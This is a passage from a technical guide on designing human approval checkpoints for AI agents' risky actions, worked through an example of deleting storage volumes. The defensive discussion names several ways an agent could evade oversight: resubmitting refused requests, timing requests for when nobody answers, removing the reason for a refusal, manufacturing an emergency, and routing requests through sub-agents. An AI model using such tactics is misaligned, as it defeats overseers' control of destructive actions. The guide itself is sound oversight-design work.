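In practice, some statements will be wrong. The software monitor that would produce them, which tracks the source of each file, was tested separately. Out of 120 requests that broke a restriction, it identified 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. Among 80 violations that depended on several earlier steps, the number it identified fell from 69 to 51 when some of the agent's activity was missing from its records.

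The storage page could fail in the same way if billing reads vol-103 through a file server, because the lookup would miss billing. A badly designed page would then show that no service uses the volume, which would give the storage lead less reason to investigate than if the page didn't mention usage. The effect line should show only what the software checked, for example "attached to file server fs-2; users of that server unknown".

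Even when the records are complete, one sentence may not be enough for a long chain. In the experiment, for violations that depended on links across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the combined statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log. The numbers are small, but the researchers suggest showing such chains step by step. For the storage request, this could be a single line:

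```
vol-103  ->  file server fs-2  ->  billing service
```

The monitor treats "unknown" as a separate result from "allowed" and "violation". When the researchers removed part of its records and blocked every unknown case automatically, only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished. They suggest sending these cases to a person instead and telling that person what evidence is missing. If the storage lead reads that nobody knows who uses fs-2, the sensible response is to ask the server's owner before deciding, but a page with only "Approve" and "Reject" doesn't offer that option.

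## Why yes or no is not enough, and which other answers to offer

If the only answers are yes and no, a storage lead who doesn't know who uses the file server fs-2 has to either guess whether deleting vol-103 is safe or message the server's owner privately. If the lead messages the owner, the log will show only a slow approval, not what the lead learned.

Refusing also stops the work, so the two idle volumes stay along with the doubtful one. Whoever was waiting for the space will want an explanation, which gives the storage lead a reason to approve that has nothing to do with safety. "Yes, but only vol-101 and vol-102" would solve the problem, but neither button allows that answer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, perhaps partly because rejecting a plan is a way to ask for a different one.

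A yes or no also gives no reason. After a bare refusal, the agent can't tell whether it chose the wrong volumes, picked a bad moment or lacked permission, so it may submit a similar request. A bare approval can mislead the agent's developers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and tired reviewers will approve those too.

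### Why rare errors get through

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an x-ray image. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They were also much quicker to answer that nothing was there when tools were rare.

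Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in people who had just learned to search bags, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe.

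People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed an enormous number of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This matters for approvals because an overall error rate can include many much rarer kinds of error. Even if 2% of deletion requests are wrong, the storage lead might see a request to delete a volume in use through a file server only once in several hundred requests.

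Researchers describe such decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people require much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 usually counts as large).

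An invented example shows the effect of such a shift. Suppose wrong requests look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than acceptable ones. A reviewer with a threshold halfway between the two averages approves 16% of the wrong requests and refuses 16% of the acceptable ones. If the threshold rises by three-quarters of a standard deviation, the reviewer approves 40% of the wrong requests and refuses 4% of the acceptable ones. The reviewer can still distinguish the two kinds of request equally well, but now needs a stronger reason to say no.

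Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An approver gets similar feedback, because each deletion that draws no complaint seems to confirm the decision. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the other way and start counting doubtful cases as bad once clear ones become rare, so an approver could also become too strict. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could not obtain data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

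Lapses of attention also seem to contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

The direction of the effect probably transfers to a hold, since the volunteers and the storage lead both have to say "nothing wrong here" over and over. These percentages don't transfer directly, because the volunteers judged hundreds of cluttered images in a row, while the storage lead reads perhaps four pages of text a day.

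*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent, with feedback, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

Changing the question worked better, but only partly. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. Across three experiments with 125 adults, the researchers no longer detected the effect. In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva also had people say whether the item they chose was a real target, and the effect returned for that yes-or-no decision.

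Every hold ends in a decision to act or not, so we can't expect extra answers to solve the problem, but they may help the approver find what needs checking. The storage page could first ask "Which of these volumes are you least sure about?", which takes a few seconds and would point the storage lead to vol-103. Nobody has yet tested this on requests from agents.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the company has to return some old storage hardware on Friday, so wrongly refusing the deletion would cost $10,000 in penalties instead of the usual $200. Suppose also that 2% of requests like this one are wrong and that a wrong deletion still costs $400,000. Asking the owner of fs-2 costs $300 in time and delay, and exposes 80% of the errors. The expected costs are:

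```
approve   0.02 × $400,000                = $8,000
refuse    0.98 × $10,000                 = $9,800
ask       $300 + 0.02 × 0.2 × $400,000   = $1,900
```

A careful storage lead who could only approve or refuse would approve, because the expected loss of $8,000 is slightly less than refusing would cost. Asking a question first reduces that loss by $6,100, because the storage lead will leave vol-103 alone if the reply exposes an error and approve if it is reassuring.

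The calculation assumes that the owner of fs-2 never objects without good reason. If the owner wrongly objected to 10% of acceptable deletions, the cost of asking would rise by $980, to $2,880, which is still far below the alternatives. Asking would break even if the question exposed only about 4% of errors.

The result depends more on how likely the request is to be wrong:

| Chance that the request is wrong | Approve | Refuse | Ask, then approve if the reply is reassuring |
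|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $200 | $9,995 | $340 |
| 0.5% | $2,000 | $9,950 | $700 |
| 2% | $8,000 | $9,800 | $1,900 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $8,000 | $16,300 |

Asking is the cheapest choice when the chance that a request is wrong is between about 0.1% and 11%. Below that range, errors are too rare to justify the $300 cost of asking. Above it, the storage lead should refuse, because even a reassuring reply leaves too much risk. At 20%, for example, about one request in 21 would still be wrong after a reassuring reply.

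The cost of refusing matters just as much. Without the Friday deadline, refusing has an expected cost of only $196, less than asking, so the storage lead should say no and let the agent come back with better information.

On the same figures, the storage lead should withhold approval at almost any real sign of trouble, even though wrong requests are so rare that people are inclined to ignore such signs. Acceptable requests are 49 times as common as wrong ones. If both mistakes were equally bad, the lead should refuse only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong request as from an acceptable one. Because a wrong approval is 40 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the evidence need only be about 1.2 times as likely to come from a wrong request.

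### The other answers

The answer area of the storage page could look like this:

```
YOUR ANSWER

[ Approve ]    [ Refuse, because... ]    [ Ask a question ]

Change it       Delete fewer volumes | Detach first | Add a condition
Involve others  Send to another approver | Add a second person
Later           Choose a date or an event
```

The person deciding can **ask a question**. The checkpoint then holds the request, sends the question to a named person or looks up a record, and adds the answer and its source to the page. A request must not stay open indefinitely because a question is unanswered.

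The source of the information given to a reviewer makes a large difference. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had language models review code changes written by other agents and answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". Organised but unchecked notes about what might be missing helped the models catch more defects but also made them reject more acceptable changes. On a small set of cases, one model caught 91% of the defects and rejected 86% of the acceptable changes. On a larger set, five of the six models improved on both counts when given the official test results. In practice, reviewers rarely have official tests, and with automatically generated checks the review process still rejected about two-thirds of the acceptable changes.

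Those reviewers were models, but people have the same reason to prefer a checked reply. If the storage lead asks the agent whether anyone uses vol-103, the agent may repeat its mistake more persuasively. The page should suggest asking the owners of the affected systems first, and label any reply from the agent as unverified. Some approvers will also ask questions to avoid deciding, which shows up in the log as questions whose answers changed nothing.

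The approver can **narrow the request**. For example, the storage lead unticks vol-103, and the checkpoint replaces the request with a new one for the other two volumes, which needs its own approval. Approvers can fall into the habit of removing one item from a long list and assuming the rest is fine. An agent trained on past approvals might also learn to ask for more than it needs, as people do when they expect to bargain.

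The named person can **approve a reversible first step**. The executor detaches the volumes for a day instead of deleting them, so the data is kept. If a service needs a volume, staff can reattach it within minutes. Suppose detaching exposes 90% of errors, each through an interruption that costs $5,000. At the 2% error rate, the expected cost is about $900, with $90 for interruptions and $800 for errors that stay hidden. That is less than half the cost of asking.

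A day without problems doesn't show that vol-103 is unused, however, because billing may read it only when it sends invoices at the end of the month. The checkpoint should treat the deletion as a separate request that includes the result of the first step, so that the storage lead doesn't approve it as a formality.

The page should let the approver **approve with conditions**, chosen from a short menu that the executor knows how to check. "Delete vol-103 only if fs-2 has opened no file on it for 30 days" works if the server keeps such records. The executor can't check "Delete it if billing is happy", because somebody would have to report that billing is happy, possibly the agent. The approver's signature has to cover the condition as well as the action, or someone could remove the condition afterwards. If the condition is false, the executor does nothing and the approval lapses.

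An approver who can't judge a request should be able to **send it to someone else** who can, such as the owner of fs-2. The new approver has to meet the same conditions as the first, and the checkpoint shows them who sent the request and why. A request could be passed along until it reaches someone lenient. A company can limit this by requiring any transfer after the first to go to a manager.

The storage lead can **add a second person** to judge the action. The lead stays responsible, and the executor waits for both signatures. The evidence from visual search is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which two readers reduced the effect of rarity and another in which they did not. One possible reason is that people who see the same low rate of bad cases can start making the same mistakes, as *Managing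 Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on labelling medical images, points out. This is a further reason to choose someone from outside the storage team. An approver can misuse this answer by adding someone only to share the blame.

The storage lead can **postpone** the decision until a date or an event, such as the end of the monthly invoice run. The checkpoint closes the request and lets the agent submit a new one then, with fresh facts. A delay alone probably won't make anyone more careful, since forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect of rarity in Wolfe's experiments. Postponing helps when new information will be available later. Otherwise, it tends to become a refusal that nobody has to explain, so the form should ask what the approver is waiting for.

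The approver can **refuse with a reason** by picking a category, such as "wrong target", "no authority" or "wrong time", and adding a sentence. The checkpoint passes the reason to the agent and shows it on any later request for the same volume, so the deputy doesn't unknowingly approve something the storage lead refused.

An agent can also use the reason for a refusal to get around it. If it learns that it can't delete vol-103 because fs-2 is using it, it might disconnect fs-2 and try again. The rules should require a separate hold for any change that would remove the reason for a refusal, even if that change would normally run without one.

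### What existing tools offer

Many ready-made approval steps, including Cloudflare's sample code and GitHub's deployment reviews, stop at two answers.

Apache Airflow is open-source software for running scheduled tasks. Its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a loop in which a reviewer can approve an agent's output, reject it or request changes in a chat window. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent uses the feedback to write a new version. By default, the reviewer sees at most five versions and has to approve or reject the fifth, because a further request for changes makes the task fail. Airflow also has a simpler gate where the reviewer can approve, edit or reject the output.

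Several parts of this design are worth copying. The limit on rounds prevents an endless exchange. Airflow stores every version with the reviewer's comments. Airflow also gives separate results for a rejection, a timeout and too many rounds, which would help an investigator.

The review loop, though, starts after the agent has produced its output, so it can't hold the tool calls the agent made along the way. An agent with a working deletion tool could erase three volumes and then submit a report for approval. The documented record of a person's answer has fields for the action, the feedback and the round, but not for the person's name. A reviewer can write a question as feedback, but the reply comes from the agent.

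Each review also occupies one of Airflow's worker processes until it ends, because the agent's working state is in that process, so a long conversation about a deletion could delay unrelated jobs. A held request avoids this because the checkpoint stores it outside the agent.

A company that uses such a tool can add the missing answers to its own checkpoint. Narrowing, first steps and postponement take little extra work because each closes one request and opens another. Questions and transfers take more because the request stays open while other people get involved.

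### Giving a reason before approving

Offering more answers doesn't ensure that the approver thinks before choosing one. Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring more effort at high-stakes moments. For example, the approver could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming an opinion. They also suggest short prompts such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and offering several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

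Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these ideas on people approving agents' actions. The experimental support for deciding first comes from other tasks. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people compared faces with help from an AI system and performed much worse when the system was wrong. It cites work by Buçinca and colleagues and by Noti and Chen suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first and then see the AI's answer as a second opinion, but calls this evidence preliminary. The face-matching participants also had nothing to lose from a mistake, which may have made them more willing to agree with the system.

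A held request makes it harder for a reviewer to decide before seeing the agent's recommendation, because the request itself is the recommendation. The storage page could first list all five of the departed customer's volumes with their current state, and have the storage lead select the ones that staff can safely delete before it shows the agent's request. If the lead selected vol-101 and vol-102, the page would then show that the agent also asked to delete vol-103. It should never add a volume to the request that only the lead selected.

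This might take an extra three minutes, so it suits only the costliest actions. For others, the page can ask for one sentence before it enables the approve button. A blank text box will soon fill up with "looks fine", and a more specific prompt is harder to answer without reading:

```
This approval assumes that (choose at least one):
[ ] nothing reads vol-103 through fs-2
[ ] the customer's contract does not require us to keep the data
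[ ] I have checked both of these
```

The first two lines come from the "Unknown" field of the request. An approver who sees that the whole decision depends on an unchecked assumption may ask about it. If the deletion turns out to be wrong, the log shows which assumption failed.

Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They propose tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask have probably stopped reviewing. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. For example, a storage lead with a quota of questions would ask pointless ones to meet it.

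### When more answers make things worse

A longer menu takes more time to use, which is a good reason not to put it on every request. For an action that could lose only a few hundred dollars, two buttons and a reason may be enough. For the storage deletion, a question that costs $300 and saves $6,100 is worth the delay. The company can keep most decisions quick by showing "approve", "refuse" and "ask" first and putting the rest one click away. If approvers ask the same question on most requests, the checkpoint should look up the answer before it notifies anyone.

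Editing raises a different concern, because the approver may create an action that nobody has reviewed. Removing items from a request doesn't always make it safer. If the three volumes together hold one database, deleting two of them destroys it as surely as deleting all three. If the agent asked to copy a volume and then delete it, removing the copy step leaves a deletion with no backup. The checkpoint can address many of these problems by working out the edited request's effect again and showing it as a new request, provided it knows how the parts depend on each other. If it doesn't, it should offer a refusal and let the agent prepare a new plan.

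Giving a reviewer more power can also spoil requests that were already right. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Mistral. In each task, one copy of a model reviewed a proposal to choose one of seven policies. The policy had to respect a limit that protected one party and, within that limit, serve the whole group as well as possible. Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if figures supplied by the reviewer and checked by software showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not.

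Under the broad rule, each model's reviews made 85 of 96 correct proposals worse. Under the narrow rule, they made none worse and repaired violations just as well. However, the narrow rule also blocked improvements to proposals that respected the limit but weren't the best available. This effect was small in these tasks but large in a second set about choosing public projects. There, the share of such proposals that became the best choice was lower than under the broad rule, by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 points with the other.

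Ali then let the reviewers choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also left 19 of 48 violations in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases. People approving real actions may behave very differently from two small models choosing from tables, so these results are weak evidence of how a storage lead would behave. But the experiment shows that the same menu can make one reviewer too passive and leave another too eager to interfere.

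An approver's powers over a held action should depend on what could go wrong. The approver may refuse without proving anything, because a mistaken refusal leaves the data in place and the agent can try again. The approver may also remove a volume from the list, subject to the dependency check. Replacing vol-102 with vol-112 is riskier, since a typing error could destroy a volume no one meant to delete, so the page should not offer that edit. Anyone who wants vol-112 deleted should submit a request for it, and someone else should decide.

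## Setting the time limit and what happens when it passes

The storage lead may not answer at all, perhaps because they are on a flight or because they read the notification and forgot about it. The checkpoint needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes in that time.

### Two clocks

A held action has two time limits: the request expiry, which limits how long the request waits for an answer, and the approval validity, which limits how long an approval can be used. In the storage example, the request arrives at 14:00 and expires at 18:00. If the storage lead approves it at 14:21, the executor has 15 minutes to act, until 14:36. An approval at 17:59 would still be valid until 18:14, because the 15 minutes start at approval.

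Requests expire because the facts behind them can go out of date and unanswered requests can pile up. The approval page rereads the state of the volumes when the storage lead opens it, but it can't detect every change. For example, the customer may have decided to come back, and that decision may not be in any system yet. An approver who returns from two weeks' leave to 40 open requests is also likely to rush through them.

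The approval validity prevents anyone from using an old approval. Without this second limit, if the executor is down when the storage lead approves the deletion and doesn't recover until Friday, it could delete the volumes three days after anyone looked at them. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that a service starts using one of the idle volumes, and a wrong deletion costs $400,000, then an approval that lasts 15 minutes adds an expected loss of about $4, compared with $400 for a day and $2,800 for a week. The executor normally needs only seconds, so a longer period gains the company very little. Tsipursky uses five minutes as an example, and adds that an approval for one payment should not carry over to a later payment in the same session.

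Some approvals need more time. If the deletion has to wait for maintenance on Friday night, the approval can cover only that period, such as 23:00 to 23:30. If two people must approve, the first approval has to stay valid until the second person approves. The checkpoint could keep the storage lead's approval until 18:00 and start the 15-minute limit when the billing owner approves.

### Limits in real systems

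Existing products give people anything from two minutes to a month to answer. The shortest limits are for confirmations on a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard way for a company to ask someone to confirm a login or a payment on their own device. The standard requires every request to expire but doesn't say how soon, though its example uses 120 seconds. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, the documentation for a commercial login service, gives a default of 120 seconds and a maximum of 300.

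Privileged-access tools, which give staff powerful permissions for a short time, typically allow a day for approval. According to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, an unanswered request expires after 24 hours, or at the start time if the access is scheduled for later. Microsoft's Entra service also gives approvers 24 hours, and customers can't change this limit.

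Tools for releasing software wait longer. According to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, an approval counts as failed after seven days without an answer, and the release stops. AWS lets customers set a different limit for each approval, from five minutes to 60 days. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* gives reviewers 30 days, but that page covers an older server edition, so a company should check the figure for its own edition.

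General-purpose tools leave more to the developer. Cloudflare's *Events and parameters* gives a default of 24 hours and a maximum of 365 days for a wait in its Workflows service, so a longer hold would need several waits in a row. AgentField's *Human approval gates in 20 lines*, a vendor's guide to pausing an agent, gives a default of 72 hours.

| System | What is waiting | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
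|---|---|---|---|
| PingOne | A login or similar confirmation | 120 seconds by default, at most 300 | The request expires and the application must ask again |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Temporary access | 24 hours, or until the planned start | The request expires and the person must ask again |
| Microsoft Entra | Temporary access | 24 hours, fixed | The person must ask again |
| Cloudflare Workflows | A step in a program | 24 hours by default, 1 second to 365 days | An error, which the developer's code must handle |
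| AgentField | An agent's run | 72 hours by default | The code receives the result "expired" |
| AWS CodePipeline | A software release | 7 days by default, 5 minutes to 60 days | The approval step fails and the release stops |
| GitHub environments | A deployment | 30 days | The deployment job fails |

None of these systems treats a missing reply as approval by default, but with Cloudflare and AgentField the outcome depends on the developer's code. Copes notes in *Workflow steps and waits* that Cloudflare's wait throws an error when it times out, so the developer has to catch the error and decide what happens next. AgentField returns "expired" as an ordinary result. Code written to "continue unless rejected" would therefore run the action after a timeout, so it should continue only if the result is "approved".

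Vendors chose these limits for different jobs, and their choices are not evidence that a particular length is safe. Two minutes is enough for a customer standing at a till. A week may suit a software release because the code under review stays the same.

The access tools also have a second time limit, which controls how long a person can keep a role. In the settings described in Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, a company sets this maximum between 1 and 24 hours, and the person can do anything the role permits during that time. An approval for a held request covers only one action, so it can expire much sooner.

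### Why silence should mean no

Arcjet recommends treating a request for an irreversible action as rejected if it expires. AWS lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake, and advises passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a deletion, the safe default is to keep the data. At a 0.5% error rate, running an unanswered deletion has an expected cost of $2,000. Keeping the volumes for another day costs about $7, and the agent can ask again the next day.

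If the checkpoint approved requests that nobody answered in time, an agent could also get a deletion approved by asking when nobody was there. An attacker who controlled the agent would submit the request on a public holiday and wait for the time limit to pass.

Arcjet allows an exception for low-stakes actions where doing nothing is worse than acting, as long as someone makes that choice deliberately and records it in the code. This amounts to "run and notify" with a delay for people to object. It could suit moving an idle volume to cheaper storage, which staff can reverse.

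### When doing nothing also causes harm

Refusing by default is harder to defend when waiting is expensive. Suppose it is 02:00 and the storage shared by all the company's services will be full by 03:00. Every service would then stop until morning, at a cost of $30,000. The agent asks to delete the three volumes, which would free enough space, but the storage lead is asleep.

On these invented figures, refusing the request when the time limit passes costs $30,000, while running the deletion unreviewed has an expected cost of $2,000. Automatic approval would be cheaper unless more than about 7% of such requests were wrong. This is a serious argument against refusing by default, though the $2,000 is an average across such requests, and this particular deletion would destroy billing data. The company also has other options if it prepares them in advance.

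| Option | In the storage case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interim action | Rent extra storage for the night, for perhaps $100 | It buys time but doesn't fix the cause |
| Faster route to a person | Phone the on-call engineer, then a second person after 10 minutes | The person who answers may know less about the volumes |
| Emergency authority | The on-call engineer deletes the idle volumes, and a colleague reviews this the next day | Nobody checks the decision beforehand |

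The interim action should come first because a mistake there would do little harm. The company can let the agent take it without approval, but only if a monitoring system the agent can't influence confirms the shortage of disk space. Otherwise, the agent could create an emergency by filling the disks with copies.

A faster route works if people are on duty to answer. If the on-call engineer is reachable 95% of the time and takes five minutes on average to reply, about 95% of calls get an answer within half an hour. Phoning a second person after ten minutes raises the share to 99.6%, assuming the two reply equally quickly and their absences are unrelated.

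Emergency authority is for cases where even this is too slow, or where the person who answers isn't the usual approver. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes one company's rule for its own staff, who need sign-off from a peer or manager during business hours but get full access without approval during on-call hours. The access is time-limited and audited. The rule lets engineers fix things at night, but full access is more than most emergencies require, and an attacker with a stolen account could wait until evening.

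A narrower rule would name the people who may act, list the actions they may take and end their authority after an hour or two. In the storage case, it might cover only volumes that no service has attached. The engineer uses an emergency route that the agent can't reach, as in an outage. On the next working day, someone who wasn't involved checks whether the emergency was real and whether renting storage would have been enough. If engineers use this authority every week, the ordinary approval route is too slow.

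If nobody answers and no interim action works, the volumes should stay, because staff can restart the services in the morning but can't recover billing data once it's deleted. Going ahead without an answer may be better when waiting could injure someone, for example when an agent asks to close a valve on a leaking gas pipe. A company that would want the valve closed even if nobody answered should put that action under "run and notify" beforehand.

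### Choosing the limit

To decide how long a request should stay open, a company needs to know how quickly the facts change, how much harm a delay would do, and how quickly people answer. The first two set the maximum time limit, and the third sets the minimum.

For the storage request, staff's plans for the volumes change faster than any other fact the page can't reread. Staff might assign the space to a new project from one day to the next, so the request should expire on the day the agent submits it. Delay costs only about $7 a day, so it doesn't shorten the limit further. If the company had to return the hardware on Friday, the request would need to expire by Thursday evening at the latest to leave time for a second attempt.

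The log shows how long people take to answer. Suppose the storage lead, when reachable, takes 60 minutes on average to reply. If a reply is equally likely to arrive in any minute, however long the request has already waited, 95% of replies arrive within three hours and 98% within four. A four-hour limit therefore allows time for almost any reply and keeps the decision on the same day. Long delays may be more common in practice, so the company should check this assumption against its log.

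If approvers need more time than the facts stay reliable, extending the limit would only allow approvals based on old information. The company should instead add approvers or find a quicker way to reach them.

Evenings and weekends complicate the time limit. If the agent asks at 17:00 on a Friday and everyone leaves at 18:00, a four-hour limit leaves only one working hour for a decision. Counting only working hours, from 09:00 to 18:00, would keep the request open until noon on Monday, 67 hours after the agent wrote it. It is simpler for the checkpoint to turn away non-urgent requests late in the day and tell the agent to submit them the next working morning with updated facts.

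The agent shouldn't be able to extend the limit. Under the standard by Fernandez and colleagues, an application may request an expiry time, but the server decides whether to use it. A checkpoint could accept a shorter limit from the agent and ignore a longer one. The agent might request a shorter limit because the deletion would be pointless after 16:00, for example.

### What a deputy adds

The 60-minute average describes only people who are reachable. Suppose each approver is reachable for 80% of requests, and the deputy receives an alert after two hours if the storage lead hasn't answered:

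```
storage lead, four hours    0.8 × (1 − e^−4)             = 78.5%
deputy, two hours left      0.8 × (1 − e^−2)             = 69.2%
at least one of them        1 − (1 − 0.785)(1 − 0.692)   = 93.4%
```

Doubling the limit to eight hours would raise the storage lead's figure only to 80.0%, because more time doesn't help if the lead is away all day. Adding the deputy raises the figure by about ten times as much as the longer limit would.

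The 93.4% figure depends on the two people's absences being unrelated, but they may attend the same meeting, or an outage may keep both busy. If they were always unreachable at the same time, the figure would fall to 79.8%, and the deputy would add little more than one percentage point. With a correlation of 0.5 between their absences, the figure would be 86.6%. If the log shows that the deputy answers far fewer than 69% of the requests that the storage lead never answers, the two are probably away together, and the company should pick a deputy with a different timetable.

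Alerting the deputy earlier brings in more answers but also interrupts the deputy more often:

| Deputy alerted | Requests that reach the deputy | Answered within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 95.4% |
| After 1 hour | 49% | 94.9% |
| After 2 hours | 31% | 93.4% |
| After 3 hours | 24% | 89.4% |

Alerting the deputy after two hours is a reasonable compromise here. Alerting after one hour would gain only 1.5 points but would send about half of all requests to the deputy. These figures are for a request that needs one approval. Deleting all three volumes also needs the billing owner's approval. If the billing owner has a deputy too and everyone answers at the same rates, both approvals arrive in time for 87% of requests.

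The schedule for the storage request could look like this:

```
14:00   notify the storage lead
15:00   remind the storage lead through another channel
16:00   alert the deputy; either person may now decide
17:30   remind both
18:00   close the request, keep the volumes, tell the agent
```

Cloudflare's sample code keeps a request open for up to seven days, sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. With a four-hour limit, the first reminder would arrive just as the request closed. The sample's escalation step only writes "Escalating to manager" to a log, so a developer who copies it has to add code that messages the manager.

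After 16:00, both people may answer. If both approve, the action still runs only once. If one approves and the other refuses, the refusal should stop the action as long as the executor hasn't started it.

### Questions and the clock

An approver who asks a question may need more time, but the information behind the request gets older while they wait for the reply. Sonrai Security's *How to action PoD requests* describes a privileged-access tool in which a request expires after 24 hours, but the timer restarts when the requester gives a justification. A request could therefore be almost two days old when someone approves it. If the requester were an agent, it could extend its own deadline by replying.

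A held request's time limit should keep running while the named person waits for an answer to a question. If the storage lead asks at 15:00 who uses fs-2, the checkpoint can give the server's owner until 17:00 to reply. It can also postpone the deputy's alert until then, because the storage lead is working on the request. If the reply arrives at 17:50, the storage lead may extend the request once, by an hour. The page then rereads the state, and the log records who extended the request. If the reply comes even later, the agent can submit a new request that includes it.

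### Checking again before execution

The executor's check just before deletion needs rules about which differences from the approval page matter. The billing service writes to vol-103 every minute, so a check that required every field to match would always fail. For an idle volume, however, a new write suggests that somebody has started using it. The rules might require that no service has become attached to any of the volumes, that the idle ones have had no new writes, and that the backup named on the page still exists. If any of these checks fails, the approval lapses and the agent must submit a new request.

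### What the agent does while it waits

While a request is open, the agent must not assume it will be approved. It may list more volumes or prepare a report. It shouldn't promise the 2.4 TB to another team, and it must not look for another way to delete the volumes.

The person who gave the agent its task also needs to know why the work has stopped. Arcjet points out that a workflow that stops without explanation looks like a bug, and suggests telling the user that the action needs approval and giving them a reference number.

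An agent that checks the status of its request every second wastes computing power. The standard by Fernandez and colleagues limits this by setting a minimum interval between checks, five seconds by default. An application that receives a "slow down" reply must add at least five seconds to the interval for all later checks. The service can also notify the application when the answer is ready, which works better for a request that may take hours.

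When a request expires, the agent must learn that nobody decided, because this calls for a different response than a refusal. PerSQL's *Failure modes*, the documentation for a database service, gives separate errors for an approval that has expired and one that a reviewer has revoked, but advises issuing the original request again in both cases. For a hold, that advice is right only after an expiry. The message could be:

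```
r-4821 expired at 18:00. Nobody approved or refused it.
No volumes were deleted.
You may submit one new request after 09:00 tomorrow.
Check the state of the volumes first.
Do not delete them in any other way.
```

The checkpoint has to enforce the last three lines, since the agent may ignore them.

### Repeated requests

An agent that could resubmit a request without limit would eventually get it approved. If each decision were independent, an approver who catches 60% of wrong requests would approve at least one of three identical wrong requests 78% of the time. Showing earlier refusals on the approval page makes the decisions less independent, but the checkpoint should also limit the number of attempts.

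Google Cloud's access tool limits requests in two ways. According to *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, nobody can request access with the same scope as a request already waiting or active. The tool also allows each user at most ten open requests for the same set of permissions. Ten would be too many for an agent if the storage lead can properly review only four requests a day.

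The checkpoint should compare requests by their targets, because an agent may reword a request or split it up. If r-4821 is open and the agent separately asks to delete vol-102, one of its three volumes, the checkpoint should return the existing request. If the agent wants to add a fourth volume, it should withdraw r-4821 and submit a new request for all four, so the approver sees them together.

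If a request expires, the agent may try once more on the next working day. With the deputy in place, the chance that both requests go unanswered is about 0.4%, if the two days are independent. A second expiry therefore suggests that something is wrong with the approver list or the notifications, and the checkpoint should alert the agent's owner instead of accepting a third request. After a refusal, the checkpoint should accept a new request only if it includes new facts from a system the agent can't edit, or if a person is willing to put their name to it.

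As another defence against unwanted requests, the standard by Fernandez and colleagues lets people have a secret code that an application must ask them for before it can send a request to their phone. This works when the person is there to start the process, but a storage agent that runs on a schedule has nobody to ask, so the checkpoint has to rely on counting requests. The count should cover every agent and sub-agent working on the same task. Otherwise, an agent that had reached its limit could have a sub-agent submit the next request.

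## Testing the checkpoint before and after it goes live

A checkpoint can look finished and still let actions through. Jarmak built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for people, then found in an audit that scripts could bypass it when some of its components were missing. The queue also didn't validate the commands it built, which made it less certain that what ran was what a person had reviewed. Another of Jarmak's systems had a check to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but it blocked nothing when one program was missing. These cases don't show how common such faults are. The faults caused by missing components are easy to find by removing a component and watching what happens.

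### Acceptance tests

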